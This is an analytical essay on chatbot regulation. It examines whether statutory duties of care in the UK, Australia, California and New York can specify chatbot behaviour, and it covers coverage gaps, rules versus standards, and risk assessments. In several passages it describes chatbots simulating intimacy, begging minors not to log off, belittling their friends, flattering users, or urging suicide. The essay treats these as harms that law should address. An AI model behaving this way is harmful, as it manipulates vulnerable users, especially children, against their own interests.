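# Can a Statutory Duty of Care Specify How Chatbots Must Behave?

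## What a duty of care is and why chatbots are hard to fit to it

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to other road users, and employers owe one to their staff. In recent years, lawmakers in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have worked to extend the idea first to social media and now to chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. Some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose assistants. Companion chatbots sustain a human-like social relationship over many sessions, either because a firm designed them to or because people use them that way. It is far from clear that such a general duty can settle how a chatbot should answer a particular person in a particular situation.

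### From negligence to regulation

The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence, the part of civil law under which an injured person can claim compensation for someone else's carelessness. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) says a claimant must establish that the defendant owed them a duty to avoid this kind of injury, that the defendant breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the damage, and that the damage was not too remote, meaning that it was of a foreseeable kind. The claim fails if any of these is missing, so a firm can be careless for years and pay nothing because nobody can prove that its carelessness caused a particular injury.

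Judges also placed two limits on negligence. They have been reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they have rarely held a defendant liable for what a third party did. The first limit is a problem for people who grow dependent or isolated through using a chatbot, because neither condition is in itself a recognised psychiatric illness. The second was a serious obstacle to claims against social networks, where the harm typically comes from another user.

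*Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) argues for a federal statute because courts provide remedies only after harm has occurred. The proposed duty would require companies whose products minors widely use to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Nonnecke works for an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the piece argues for one side, but its point about courts is hard to dispute. Parents are already suing chatbot developers for negligent design, and they sue only after they believe a product has harmed their child.

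Britain has had a law like this for workplaces for half a century. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and imposes a second duty towards outsiders whom the business may affect. The Act names a few measures, such as safe machinery and training, but otherwise leaves employers to assess their own risks and choose their own precautions. Detailed regulations apply only where the danger is very great. A regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigates, approves codes, and can serve an improvement notice or a prohibition notice against a particular activity, with prosecution as the last resort.

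An inspector who finds an unguarded saw can act before anyone is injured. Woods and Perrin write that in a system of this kind, the question of what caused one individual's injury "falls away", leaving the question of whether the employer took enough care. The duty does not require absolute safety. An employer may refuse a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and does not breach the duty by failing to guard against a danger that nobody knew about.

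### How the idea reached the internet

Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create the communications regulator Ofcom, began adapting this model to social media in early 2018. Their draft duty would have required each operator to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that its service did not harm its users. A regulator would then run a cycle of agreeing on a test for some harm, measuring it, having the company invest in reducing it, and measuring again. Individuals would have had no right to sue for a breach.

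Carnegie UK's *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care* made a practical case for keeping the duty general. It pointed out that the 1974 duty still works in workplaces very different from those of 1974, and argued that social media were too broad and changed too fast for anyone to write detailed rules into law. The Carnegie UK Trust, the charity that supported the work, contrasted this approach with regulating individual pieces of content. Companies would instead have to assess the risks in their systems and then run safer ones.

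Ministers took up the idea, and the Home Office's *Online Harms White Paper Factsheet* (2019) announced a new statutory duty of care enforced by an independent regulator. Woods and Perrin (2021), in *Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care*, describe their model as the basis for that plan. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament eventually passed, is more specific. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, summarises it as a framework of systems and processes to protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful or age-inappropriate content. Ofcom issues codes of practice that set out measures firms can take to comply.

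Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, argue that the British duty of care ended up as risk regulation, a set of fairly specific rules with protection from liability for firms that follow them. They think any broad duty comes under pressure to become more specific because companies want to know the extent of their liabilities. For companion chatbots, they propose a general, open-ended duty that firms could not meet by checking boxes. Their position is reasonable, but the companies' complaint also has some merit, for reasons that the theory of legal rules explains.

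### Standards and rules

"Take reasonable care" is a standard, while "Remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine" is a rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes the two only by when their content is set. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court or other adjudicator sets the content of a standard afterwards. In Kaplow's pollution example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that no one may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

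Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret before people act and to apply when an adjudicator later reviews what they did. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. But a rule can cover too much or too little. The three-hour reminder interrupts a 17-year-old who is revising chemistry, and does nothing about a conversation that becomes harmful within twenty minutes. A standard can cover that conversation, but the developer has to guess months ahead what a regulator will later call reasonable, and has to rebuild the product if the guess is wrong.

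Rules and standards differ only in degree. Kaplow observes that if everybody knows an adjudicator will rely on a particular government study of dangerous substances, a bare standard works almost like a rule that incorporates the study. Similarly, a vague duty supplemented by a detailed and authoritative code may give a developer nearly as much guidance as a list of commands. Kaplow also warns against assuming that standards are subtler than rules. A jury deciding what safety measures were appropriate may well weigh fewer considerations than a long safety regulation covers.

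A flexible duty also requires different things of different firms. Nonnecke answers the worry about start-ups by noting that reasonableness depends on the situation, so a small firm would probably not face the same expectations as the largest ones. That is true, but it also means that a small firm cannot be sure it has met its own duty by copying a large firm, or tell from the large firm's practices how much less would be enough.

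### What sets a chatbot apart from a social network

Woods and Perrin aimed their British proposal at services with a strong element of two-way or multiway communication that displayed users' content publicly or to a large audience. They deliberately excluded private one-to-one communication. In the parliamentary statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), the minister said that companies would have to do what was reasonable to prevent harmful material from "reaching" users. The word "reaching" implies that the material already exists and that someone else made it.

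In a chatbot conversation, the provider's own system produces the words. This makes responsibility simpler in one respect, since no malicious third party comes between the company and the user, but it makes harm harder to prevent. A social network can examine a post before or after it spreads, take it down, and recognise copies. A chatbot's reply does not exist until the system generates it for one user, and it depends partly on what that user typed.

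A chatbot's replies also vary. A language model usually chooses each piece of text with an element of chance, so the same message sent twice can get a careful answer and then a careless one. A single good answer in a test therefore proves little. Testers can estimate a rate of failure, but that rate may shift whenever the provider updates the model, and a general duty doesn't specify how low it must be. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 0.15 percent of interactions on its platform involve suicidal thoughts or intent, which they translate into more than a million conversations a week. At that volume, a system that fails in one such conversation in ten thousand would still fail in more than a hundred every week. Workplace law has always tolerated some remaining risk, so the concept of reasonable practicability can in principle allow for some failures, but it is difficult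 to say how many.

Regulators of social media take for granted that other people can see a public post and report it. They lose this source of evidence with companion chats, which nobody but the user sees. A provider or regulator who wants to check a chat has to read what may be the most intimate writing a person produces.

The deepest problem is probably the length of people's interactions with chatbots. Fraser and colleagues argue that the harms of companion chatbots rarely arise from isolated utterances. Emotional dependency, reinforced false beliefs and the erosion of other relationships may emerge gradually over many exchanges. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article from the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* raises a similar concern. The article gives the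 example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. The child might stop talking to the friends even if every reply is unobjectionable, and rules against unlawful or prohibited messages would not cover that harm.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Fraser and colleagues treat the known deaths and breakdowns as sentinel events, which reveal plausible mechanisms of harm but don't establish general causation. They also report that companion chatbots often complement human relationships, and that people use them for support through stress or loss. So a helpful conversation can look much the same as the early stage of a harmful one, and a company that cuts off harmful conversations early will also cut off some helpful ones.

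Chatbot use is now common in the UK. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) draws on an August and September survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Among the children who use the internet, 81 percent had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* puts the comparable figure for adults at 64 percent, and reports that 35 percent of the children who use chatbots do so daily. (Telecompaper gives the age range for the 81 percent as 11 to 17, while Children of the Digital Age gives 8 to 17.) Of the young users, 53 percent said they used chatbots for schoolwork or homework, and 9 percent said they had used one for company or for someone to talk to.

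Nine percent of users is a minority, though across the wider age range it comes to about 7 percent of all British children online. The figure may also leave out some relevant uses, because a child who asks for advice about a friend may not think of that as company. The survey measures what children report doing and cannot show whether chatbots harmed them. It does suggest that a lawmaker cannot treat the problem as limited to apps that advertise companionship, since a child can open an assistant for a maths problem and then ask the same assistant why a friend has stopped speaking to them.

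### Four tests and an invented case

A duty of care specifies a chatbot's behavior only if it gives usable answers to people with different jobs to do. Four tests capture that:

1. Could a developer tell in advance what to build? "Act in the user's best interests" states an aim, but an engineer needs to know which features to add, change or leave out.
2. Could an auditor test it? Someone outside the product team should be able to run the system, long conversations included, and reach a result that a second auditor would also reach.
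3. Could a regulator or court enforce it? An official has to be able to identify a breach, prove it with evidence that can actually be obtained, and order something that would put it right.
4. Does it leave useful conversation intact? A chatbot that refuses every mention of sadness is safe from one kind of complaint, and of no use to a person who wanted to talk about a bad day.

The tests can conflict. A flat ban on emotional conversation with minors would do fairly well on the first three, at least where the provider knows a user's age, but badly on the fourth. An instruction to respond with care and good judgment would leave plenty of room for useful conversation, but two auditors might never agree on whether a system had followed it.

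An invented case shows the kind of situation the tests must cover. A 15-year-old talks every night to a character on a companion app. The character has a name, a personality and a memory of their earlier conversations. One night the teenager writes that they no longer want to be here, without explaining what "here" means, and in the same message asks for a reply in character. No one else is in the conversation, and the provider's software will reply within a few seconds.

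## Which chatbots the laws cover

A duty of care protects people only if the law applies to the service they use. The 15-year-old in the invented case might use an app whose provider has extensive duties under British law, or a nearly identical one whose provider has none. The difference could depend on whether users can show each other the characters they have made.

### Britain's three gateways

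Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act with social networks, search engines and pornography sites in mind, and the Act covers a chatbot only if it resembles one of them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) describes the three kinds of service covered. User-to-user services let people share messages, images or other content with other people. Search services let people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot, and must use highly effective age assurance, meaning a reliable way of establishing a user's age, to keep children out.

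A standalone companion that answers from its own model without searching, and gives users no way to share what it writes, falls outside the Act unless it can generate pornography. CMS, a law firm, names Replika as an app that may not be covered, because its users talk to an AI companion but not to one another. Ofcom's description of the pornography covered mentions images, video and audio, so such a companion appears to stay outside the Act even if it writes sexual stories in plain text.

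An assistant that searches the live web is a search service, and its provider has to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content, or children encountering harmful content. But the Act frames those duties around "search content", and a reply that comforts a lonely teenager without consulting any website doesn't seem to qualify. On a strict reading, the duties could apply to one of the assistant's replies but not the next.

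An app where users publish characters for others to talk to is a user-to-user service under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's open letter to providers says such services must assess risks, take proportionate measures to manage them, give users an easy way to report illegal posts and, under its draft codes, name a person accountable for compliance. The character is clearly something one user has shared with another, but the status of what it then says in private is less clear. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, accepts that letting users share a chatbot's output makes a site a user-to-user service, but questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is the kind of content that triggers the safety duties. A company could therefore be covered by the Act, pay for risk assessments and moderators, and still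 argue that a teenager's nightly conversation with a character is outside the regulator's remit.

These distinctions made sense for the services Parliament had in view, because sharing gives harmful material an audience and search engines lead people to it. The risk from a companion chatbot comes mostly from long private conversations, which neither sharing nor search makes more dangerous. Sharing might even make them slightly safer, because someone else could notice a problem. Yet a provider could leave the user-to-user category by removing the share button, which would make the conversations harder for anyone outside the company to see.

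In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), the government accepts that the Act has an "uneven application" to generative AI services. The problem had already arisen that February. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, explains that Ofcom continued its investigation of the social network X over its Grok chatbot but decided against investigating xAI, the company behind the standalone Grok app.

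### The power to close the gap

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the Secretary of State to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation. The section defines an "AI service" as an internet service that can generate AI content, regardless of how much of the service's content is AI-generated. This very broad definition covers ChatGPT, every companion app, every online image generator, and probably the help window on a furniture shop's website.

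Ministers can then narrow it by exempting particular kinds of service or setting thresholds below which the duties don't apply. They may also treat different kinds of AI service differently. The duties may copy or resemble those that social networks and search engines already have for illegal content, and ministers may add duties to report child sexual abuse material and to deal with fraudulent advertising. They may also give Ofcom powers to demand information, issue codes of practice and impose fines. The regulations can cover foreign providers whose services have links with the UK.

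The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defends leaving so much to later regulations. Its main reasons are that evidence about which measures work is not yet available, and that chatbots operate so differently from search engines and social networks that they need more tailored duties. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, similarly wrote that simply adding chatbots to the existing Act might not be straightforward. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they can normally only accept or reject them as a whole.

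The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but developers need a rule, and so far there is only a power to make one. A company designing a companion app at the end of 2026 knows it will probably have duties in Britain, but not when they will begin or how they will differ from a social network's.

On 8 December 2026, about three weeks before a statutory deadline for reporting its progress to Parliament, the government announced a consultation on which services the law should cover and what it should require of them (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). These services include image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Each provider would have to assess how likely its service is to generate illegal material and act to reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine providers that failed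 to do so up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to lay regulations in Parliament later that year.

Which chatbots are covered will depend largely on the thresholds. If ministers set them by number of users, as legislators often do to spare small firms, the rules would cover the big assistants but might miss a companion app with 50,000 devoted users and two people handling complaints. That app could well be riskier for its users than the big assistants are for theirs.

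### What a limit to illegal content leaves out

Regulations under this power can cover only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which are serious crimes listed in the Online Safety Act. Ministers cannot use the power to extend the Act's separate duties to protect children from harmful but lawful material, or to change the Act's definition of harm.

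If a teenager tells a chatbot character that they no longer want to be here, and the character urges them to end their life, the new duties would concern that reply, because the government's targets include content that encourages or assists suicide. If the character missed the meaning and kept flirting, or begged the teenager not to log off, it would probably not have produced anything illegal. Months of conversation that gradually replaced the teenager's friends would probably not be illegal either.

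Even the worst chatbot reply can be hard to classify as illegal, because criminal offences usually depend partly on intent, and it is not obvious whose intent counts when a model produces the words. Taylor Wessing point out that if output does not meet the Act's definition of illegal content, the service has nothing it must act on. The drafters seem to have anticipated at least part of this problem, since ministers may amend any provision of the Act that mentions a bot or an automated tool.

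A separate power in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 allows ministers to require specified internet services to prevent or restrict access by children, to protect them from "a risk of harm". That phrase is not limited to illegal harm. MLex's *UK consultation outcome previews wider online safety restrictions* (2026) reported in June that the government planned to limit sexually explicit chatbot functions and strengthen age checks.

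Britain has given ministers one power over illegal output and another over children's access, but neither looks like a general duty of care for the people who use companion chatbots. Keeping children away from a service or a feature is a blunter remedy than making the service take care. It does little for a 17-year-old who may still lawfully talk to a companion every night, and nothing for adults, who also use chatbots for companionship, according to Ofcom.

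### Australia's broader starting point

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 has a wider category, the "designated internet service". This residual class covers many services that let people access material online but are not social networks or messaging services. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online regulator, has used it to regulate some generative AI. A standalone chatbot can therefore fall within Australian law even if it does not work like a search engine.

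The government's 2026 bill would apply a duty of care to an "online service". *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*, a summary of the September draft by the law firm Lander & Rogers, describes a duty that covers a broad range of providers and treats AI services as part of the reform. The House of Representatives then amended the bill. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined separately which services the duty would cover and whether its standard was clear enough.

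Coverage deserves separate treatment from the clarity of the standard, because a clear standard doesn't help someone whose app the law leaves out. Whether the law covers companion chatbots depends largely on whether its definition of an online service requires that users be able to share what the AI produces. A definition with that condition would give Australia the same gap that Britain is now trying to close, since the most private companions would be the most likely to fall outside the law.

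### How California and New York define a companion

Both American statutes define the chatbots they cover by their relationship with the user, rather than by whether they search the web or let people share content. California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

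New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". To qualify, the system must retain information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

New York's law joins these features with "and", so a developer could remove the unprompted questions and argue that the product was no longer an AI companion, even if it remembered everything and discussed little except the user's private life. Removing the questions might benefit users, since such questions can prolong a conversation, but it would also prevent the chatbot from asking a withdrawn teenager whether they are all right.

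The exemptions differ too. California exempts bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. It also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and voice-operated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to draw an emotional response. New York exempts customer service and internal business tools, along with systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. It has no video game exemption, though an ordinary game character would rarely have all three features in New York's definition.

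Most of the exemptions are sensible, since a bot that tracks parcels doesn't need suicide-prevention rules. But California's exemption for games can discourage developers from letting characters help a player who mentions self-harm. For example, a fantasy game keeps its exemption if its tavern keeper can't discuss the subject, but may count as a companion chatbot if he can respond kindly and suggest a helpline. A small studio can therefore comply most cheaply by having the character change the subject.

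### Where a general-purpose assistant falls

The hardest case for all these definitions is an assistant like ChatGPT, which people use mainly for other things and sometimes for company.

New York's definition depends largely on the product's purpose. A firm that sells its assistant as a tool for work and research can cite the exemption for systems "primarily designed and marketed" that way, and can argue that it never designed the product to simulate a relationship. Its case is weaker if the assistant remembers personal details and asks how the user is feeling. A purpose test helps developers because they usually know what they set out to build. It also gives them a good deal of control over whether the law applies, because they write the marketing. But marketing an assistant for spreadsheet work doesn't change how it affects someone who talks to it about their divorce every evening.

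Under California's wording, the firm would have a much weaker case that the same assistant falls outside the law. The assistant gives adaptive, human-like responses, and if it has memory, it can sustain a relationship across sessions. The productivity exemption covers a bot used solely for the listed purposes, which is hard to claim for a product that will discuss anything. The firm could still argue that "social needs" means something more than friendly conversation, and the phrase is vague enough to make that argument worth making. An auditor could at least test the system by talking to it over several weeks and seeing whether it takes on the role of a friend.

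A definition based on capability covers almost every good language model, so legislators have to narrow it through exemptions. Firms have the most to gain from favorable wording in those exemptions. Britain's definition of "AI service" is the extreme case, since it covers every service that can generate content and leaves ministers to decide later which ones to exempt.

Defining chatbots by actual use would fit the harm most closely, because the law would treat an assistant as a companion if people used it as one. But a developer cannot know before launch how people will use a product, and that use may change within months. To track it, the provider would have to classify private conversations, including those of people who would strongly object.

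A use test also needs a threshold, and whether that is a percentage or a number of users affects which chatbots the law covers. For example, an assistant might have 100 million users, 2 percent of whom use it for company, while a companion app has half a million users who all do. A law that applied only where most use was companionship would cover the app but not the assistant, even though four times as many people would rely on the assistant for company. Ofcom's survey points to a similar pattern, since far more young users turned to chatbots for schoolwork than for company.

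A chatbot's capability is probably the best test of whether a law should bind its provider, because a developer can apply it before launch and a regulator can check it without reading users' messages. How the chatbot is being used is a better basis for deciding what the provider must do, and when. A general-purpose assistant could then have few obligations while it helps with algebra and more when a user asks why a friend has stopped replying. Britain's workplace law works similarly, binding both sawmills and accountants' offices but requiring very different precautions from each.

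## How a general duty becomes a concrete obligation

Australia created a general duty of care that applies to chatbots when Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Labor government had struck a deal with the Greens to get it through the Senate. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), the Act sets minimum safety standards for online services, including games, apps and AI chatbots. Those standards are broad, and someone still has to turn them into instructions an engineer could follow.

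In May the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) described the planned framework, and on 8 September ministers released an exposure draft (a bill published for comment). The law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) gives 22 September as the closing date, so the public had two weeks to respond. The House of Representatives amended the bill and passed it on 28 October, a Senate committee reported on 20 November, and the Greens' amendments followed within days. Because several provisions moved or changed during this process, the September draft isn't a reliable guide to every word of the Act, but it is still the best way to understand how the duty works step by step.

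### What the duty asks for

The September draft required anyone responsible for an online service to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". This included the company providing the service and anyone able to control it day to day. If a small firm builds a companion app on a model licensed from a large laboratory, the small firm is responsible. The laboratory might be too, if it can change the model's behavior from one day to the next.

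The draft had a category for services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another online service. The sharing condition could have excluded the most private companion apps. But the draft also covered every "designated internet service", a residual class that doesn't require sharing, so a companion app probably couldn't have avoided coverage by removing its sharing feature.

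Ministers could exempt services that posed little risk. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, gave a café's or bookkeeper's website as an example. The draft also allowed exemptions for services with minimal use in Australia, however risky they were. A minister who used that power freely could exempt a companion app with a few thousand devoted Australian users.

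A "safe online environment" was one in which everyone in Australia was protected from "seriously harmful material and conduct". Children were also protected from other listed harmful material and from harms associated with a service's design features. To comply, a company had to manage those features appropriately, assess its risks in writing, and take effective measures in response. Failing to do any one of these was itself a breach, so a company that never wrote a risk assessment would be in breach even if its chatbot had behaved perfectly.

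### The lists of harms

The draft's list of seriously harmful material covered, among other things, child sexual abuse, grooming, threats of violence, support for terrorist organisations, and anything that encourages people to consider suicide or harm themselves. The list for children added pornography, encouragement of disordered eating, bullying, and hostile attitudes towards women. (Parliament later amended the wording on women.)

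One provision fits chatbots unusually well because it covers harm from material or conduct "whether or not engaged in or experienced by a user". A chatbot isn't a user, so without those words a company might have argued that nobody had done anything. The provision also doesn't require anyone to have intended harm, which avoids the question, raised by British law, of whose intention counts when a model produces the words.

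The lists fit less well in another respect. Most of their entries concern material that encourages, promotes, incites or instructs, which covers replies that push someone towards harm. A chatbot can also fail a person by not noticing that they are in trouble, and these entries don't cover that failure.

*What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), an explainer in The Point, a publication of the Australia Institute think tank, describes two changes between the draft and the bill. The draft let the minister add new harms by regulation, but the government dropped that power after a backlash. The bill also added a category of excluded material that companies have no obligation to suppress, including content connected with public health, harm reduction, journalism, academic research and entertainment such as film and television.

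The public health exclusion should reassure a developer whose chatbot gives frank advice about self-harm, but the entertainment exclusion is harder to apply. The makers of a role-playing app could argue that everything their characters write is fiction and therefore entertainment. A court would probably not treat a user's nightly private relationship with a character like a television drama, but the argument would be stronger for a horror story that a teenager and a chatbot write together.

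Ministers can no longer extend the lists, so an unlisted harm is covered only if Parliament adds it or it falls under the remaining catch-all. For children, the catch-all covers any other material or conduct that may cause them serious harm. This could include almost anything a companion chatbot might do, and it gives developers very little idea of what it covers. The bill, as The Point describes it, has no equivalent for adults.

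The draft also exempted lawful communications "occurring in private solely between consenting adults". This would exempt a private conversation between two consenting adults, but the duty could still apply to the same conversation between an adult and a companion chatbot, because the chatbot is not an adult.

### Simulated intimacy and a child's dependence

The most specific provision on chatbots came from Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House. Her amendment added a form of chatbot behavior to the harms from which services must protect children. It covers material or conduct only if it simulates emotional intimacy and also encourages or fosters a child's dependence on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes this wording, relying on reporting by the Guardian. The government accepted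 the amendment after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed alarm about people who call a chatbot their best friend.

Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* makes clear that the amendment doesn't bar children from using chatbots. The reported Senate changes concerned fines and lawsuits, so Chaney's wording probably reached the Act unchanged, though this is an inference.

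To apply the amendment, an auditor would have to establish four things, and a transcript is better evidence for some than for others.

| Element | What a transcript can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user is a child | Mentions of school, parents or a birthday | The user's actual age |
| The chatbot simulates emotional intimacy | Declarations of love, or claims to have missed the user | Where ordinary warmth becomes intimacy |
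| It encourages or fosters dependence on itself | Pleas not to log off, or promises that only it understands | Whether the child has become dependent |
| The dependence is in place of human relationships | Remarks that belittle friends or family | Whether the child sees friends less, and why |

The provision requires both intimacy and dependence, which narrows it a good deal. It doesn't cover a warm tutor that sends the child back to their classmates, or a homework assistant that the child can't manage without but that never pretends to be close to them.

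Auditors can tell more easily whether a chatbot character encourages dependence than whether it fosters it. Encouragement is usually explicit in the text. If a character tells a 13-year-old that her friends will never understand her as it does, two auditors will probably agree that it is encouraging dependence. But a character can foster dependence without saying anything that looks wrong, by answering at three in the morning, remembering her dog's name, and continuing the conversation for as long as she wants. An auditor would need months of conversation to see a pattern, and would also need to know what was happening in the child's life offline.

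Taken literally, "in place of" also seems to require existing relationships for the chatbot to displace, but some of the children most at risk have few friends to begin with. A sensible court would probably include friendships that a child might otherwise have formed, though their loss would be even harder to prove.

Telecompaper's summary refers to chatbots "designed to" simulate intimacy, but the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes doesn't include that condition. Under the quoted wording, a general-purpose assistant could breach the duty by the way it treats a lonely child, even if nobody meant it to be a companion. A firm couldn't defend itself by showing that it marketed the assistant for work on spreadsheets, as it might try to do under New York's definition.

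Bot Mutiny adds that the reporting doesn't explain how anyone would judge whether a platform had simulated intimacy or fostered dependence. A cautious developer could still instruct characters talking to minors not to profess love, make users feel guilty about leaving, or belittle their friends. These instructions would address most of what "encourages" covers but do little about "fosters", because a child can become dependent on a chatbot that obeys all of them.

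### Features drawn from social media

The draft also listed the design features that a company must manage: recommendation systems, endless feeds, counts of how many people have viewed a user's posts or want notifications about them, material that disappears after a limited time, and restrictions that reserve some of these for people with accounts. These features are familiar from Instagram. The list omits persona, memory and flattery, which probably do most to keep people talking to a companion chatbot.

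A chatbot's memory comes closest to the draft's definition of a recommender, which was a feature that selects material using information linked to a user's account and then displays it to that user. A chatbot that brings up a quarrel from last week does something very similar. Its provider could reply that the chatbot generates material rather than selecting it, and it is unclear from the definition which reading is right.

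The definition of an endless feed included a feed that has an end, but to which the service adds material "in response to the end-user's input". A chat window fits that description almost perfectly, since the conversation stops until the user types and then grows. If the definition covers chat at all, it covers every chatbot, including one that only answers questions about tax, and gives a regulator no way to tell harmless chatbots from harmful ones.

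A persona doesn't resemble anything on the draft's list of design features. Neither does flattery, which is a tendency in the model's replies and has no button or setting. But the list was not exhaustive, since the draft said design features "include" those named. A regulator could therefore argue that an affectionate character with a fixed personality is a design feature too. That reading is reasonable, but a company would change nothing unless it accepted the reading or the regulator won the point in court.

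The Act also obliges companies to offer "user empowerment tools", which let people control how such features operate. The draft would have let the minister require specific tools from specific services. On social media, users must be able to turn off the recommendation algorithm. The equivalent for a companion might be a switch that turns off its memory or makes its manner more neutral. This would be useful to an adult who is worried about their own habits, but a teenager who is attached to a character is unlikely to use it.

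### Weighing a precaution

No provider can prevent every bad reply, so much depends on how much effort the law requires. The draft set this through its definition of "reasonably practicable". A company had to weigh how likely and how serious the harm might be, what it knew or should have known about the risk and ways of reducing it, and whether suitable precautions were available. Only then could it consider whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. These factors follow Australia's workplace safety law almost exactly. The draft also added the effect on the privacy a reasonable person would expect, which is rarely an issue in a factory.

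An example with invented numbers shows how much this test can determine. Suppose a companion app handles a million conversations a week, and 1,500 of them contain signs of suicidal thinking. The provider is considering a classifier, a second program that checks each message for signs of danger. It would catch 90 percent of the 1,500 and wrongly flag 1 percent of the other conversations.

The classifier would correctly flag 1,350 conversations, miss 150, and wrongly interrupt nearly 10,000 others. The possible harm is death, the provider can hardly claim not to know about the risk, and the technology exists. Almost any regulator would conclude that the provider should run some kind of classifier, even though software would then read every message.

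The company's engineers would find it harder to decide whether to make the classifier more sensitive, so that it caught half of the remaining 150 but interrupted twice as many other people. The test lists the factors they should consider, but doesn't specify how many unnecessary interruptions finding one more person would justify. Two competent companies could weigh those factors honestly and choose different sensitivities.

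The final Act may not include this test. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the finished law as requiring services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". By November the matters for companies to consider had moved into their own section, and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee discussed privacy and cost separately under it. The committee also discussed whether the main standard was clear. Cost was evidently still under discussion, but that doesn't establish whether the final Act lets a company rely on it, or on what terms.

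Under a test of gross disproportion, a company must sometimes spend more on a precaution than its expected benefit would justify. If the Act now requires only "appropriate" action, cost will presumably still matter, because few people would call a ruinously expensive precaution appropriate. But the company might be able to refuse a precaution that cost only slightly more than it was worth. Courts have also spent decades interpreting "reasonably practicable" in workplace cases, whereas "appropriate action" is vaguer and has less history to guide anyone.

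### From a risk assessment to an order

Companies are the first to make the duty specific, because each must assess its own risks in writing. The September draft required a company to identify every reasonably foreseeable risk, the features and content that cause it, and the people it might affect. The company then had to judge how likely and severe each risk was, describe its precautions, and record how well it expected them to work and why. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before any change that could introduce new risks. It had to keep each assessment for six years and give it to the eSafety Commissioner within 30 days of a request.

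A new model can change how every character on an app behaves. Under the draft, a provider would have to assess before switching models whether the new one was more likely to flatter users or miss signs of distress, and explain its reasoning. This requirement would change chatbot developers' work more than the draft's broad phrase about a safe environment.

The assessment also had to cover all foreseeable risks, "including" those relevant to the duty, which implies that it extended beyond the listed harms. An adult's growing dependence on a companion chatbot doesn't appear on either list, but a company that sells companions can foresee it. Since the company also had to take effective measures in response to its assessments, this may be the main way the Australian scheme protects adults from harms that develop slowly, although the route is indirect and a company could dispute it.

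The arrangement is weak because companies define their own responsibilities. Digital Rights Watch's *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026) supports a duty of care, but warns that it will rely even more on large technology companies to decide what is safe and appropriate. A company also has a reason to keep its records vague, because if it records that its characters beg teenagers to stay online and then does nothing, the regulator can use that record against it.

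Among other powers, the draft let the Commissioner set binding requirements for assessments, including "standards, benchmarks or other metrics". This may be the most useful provision for chatbots. She could, for example, require every provider to run the same set of long simulated conversations with a distressed teenager, and publish a common method for counting failures. Companies would still choose their own precautions but would have to measure them in the same way.

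The draft also allowed her to publish guidelines to assist companies, but didn't require it. Following the guidelines wouldn't prove that a company had met its duty.

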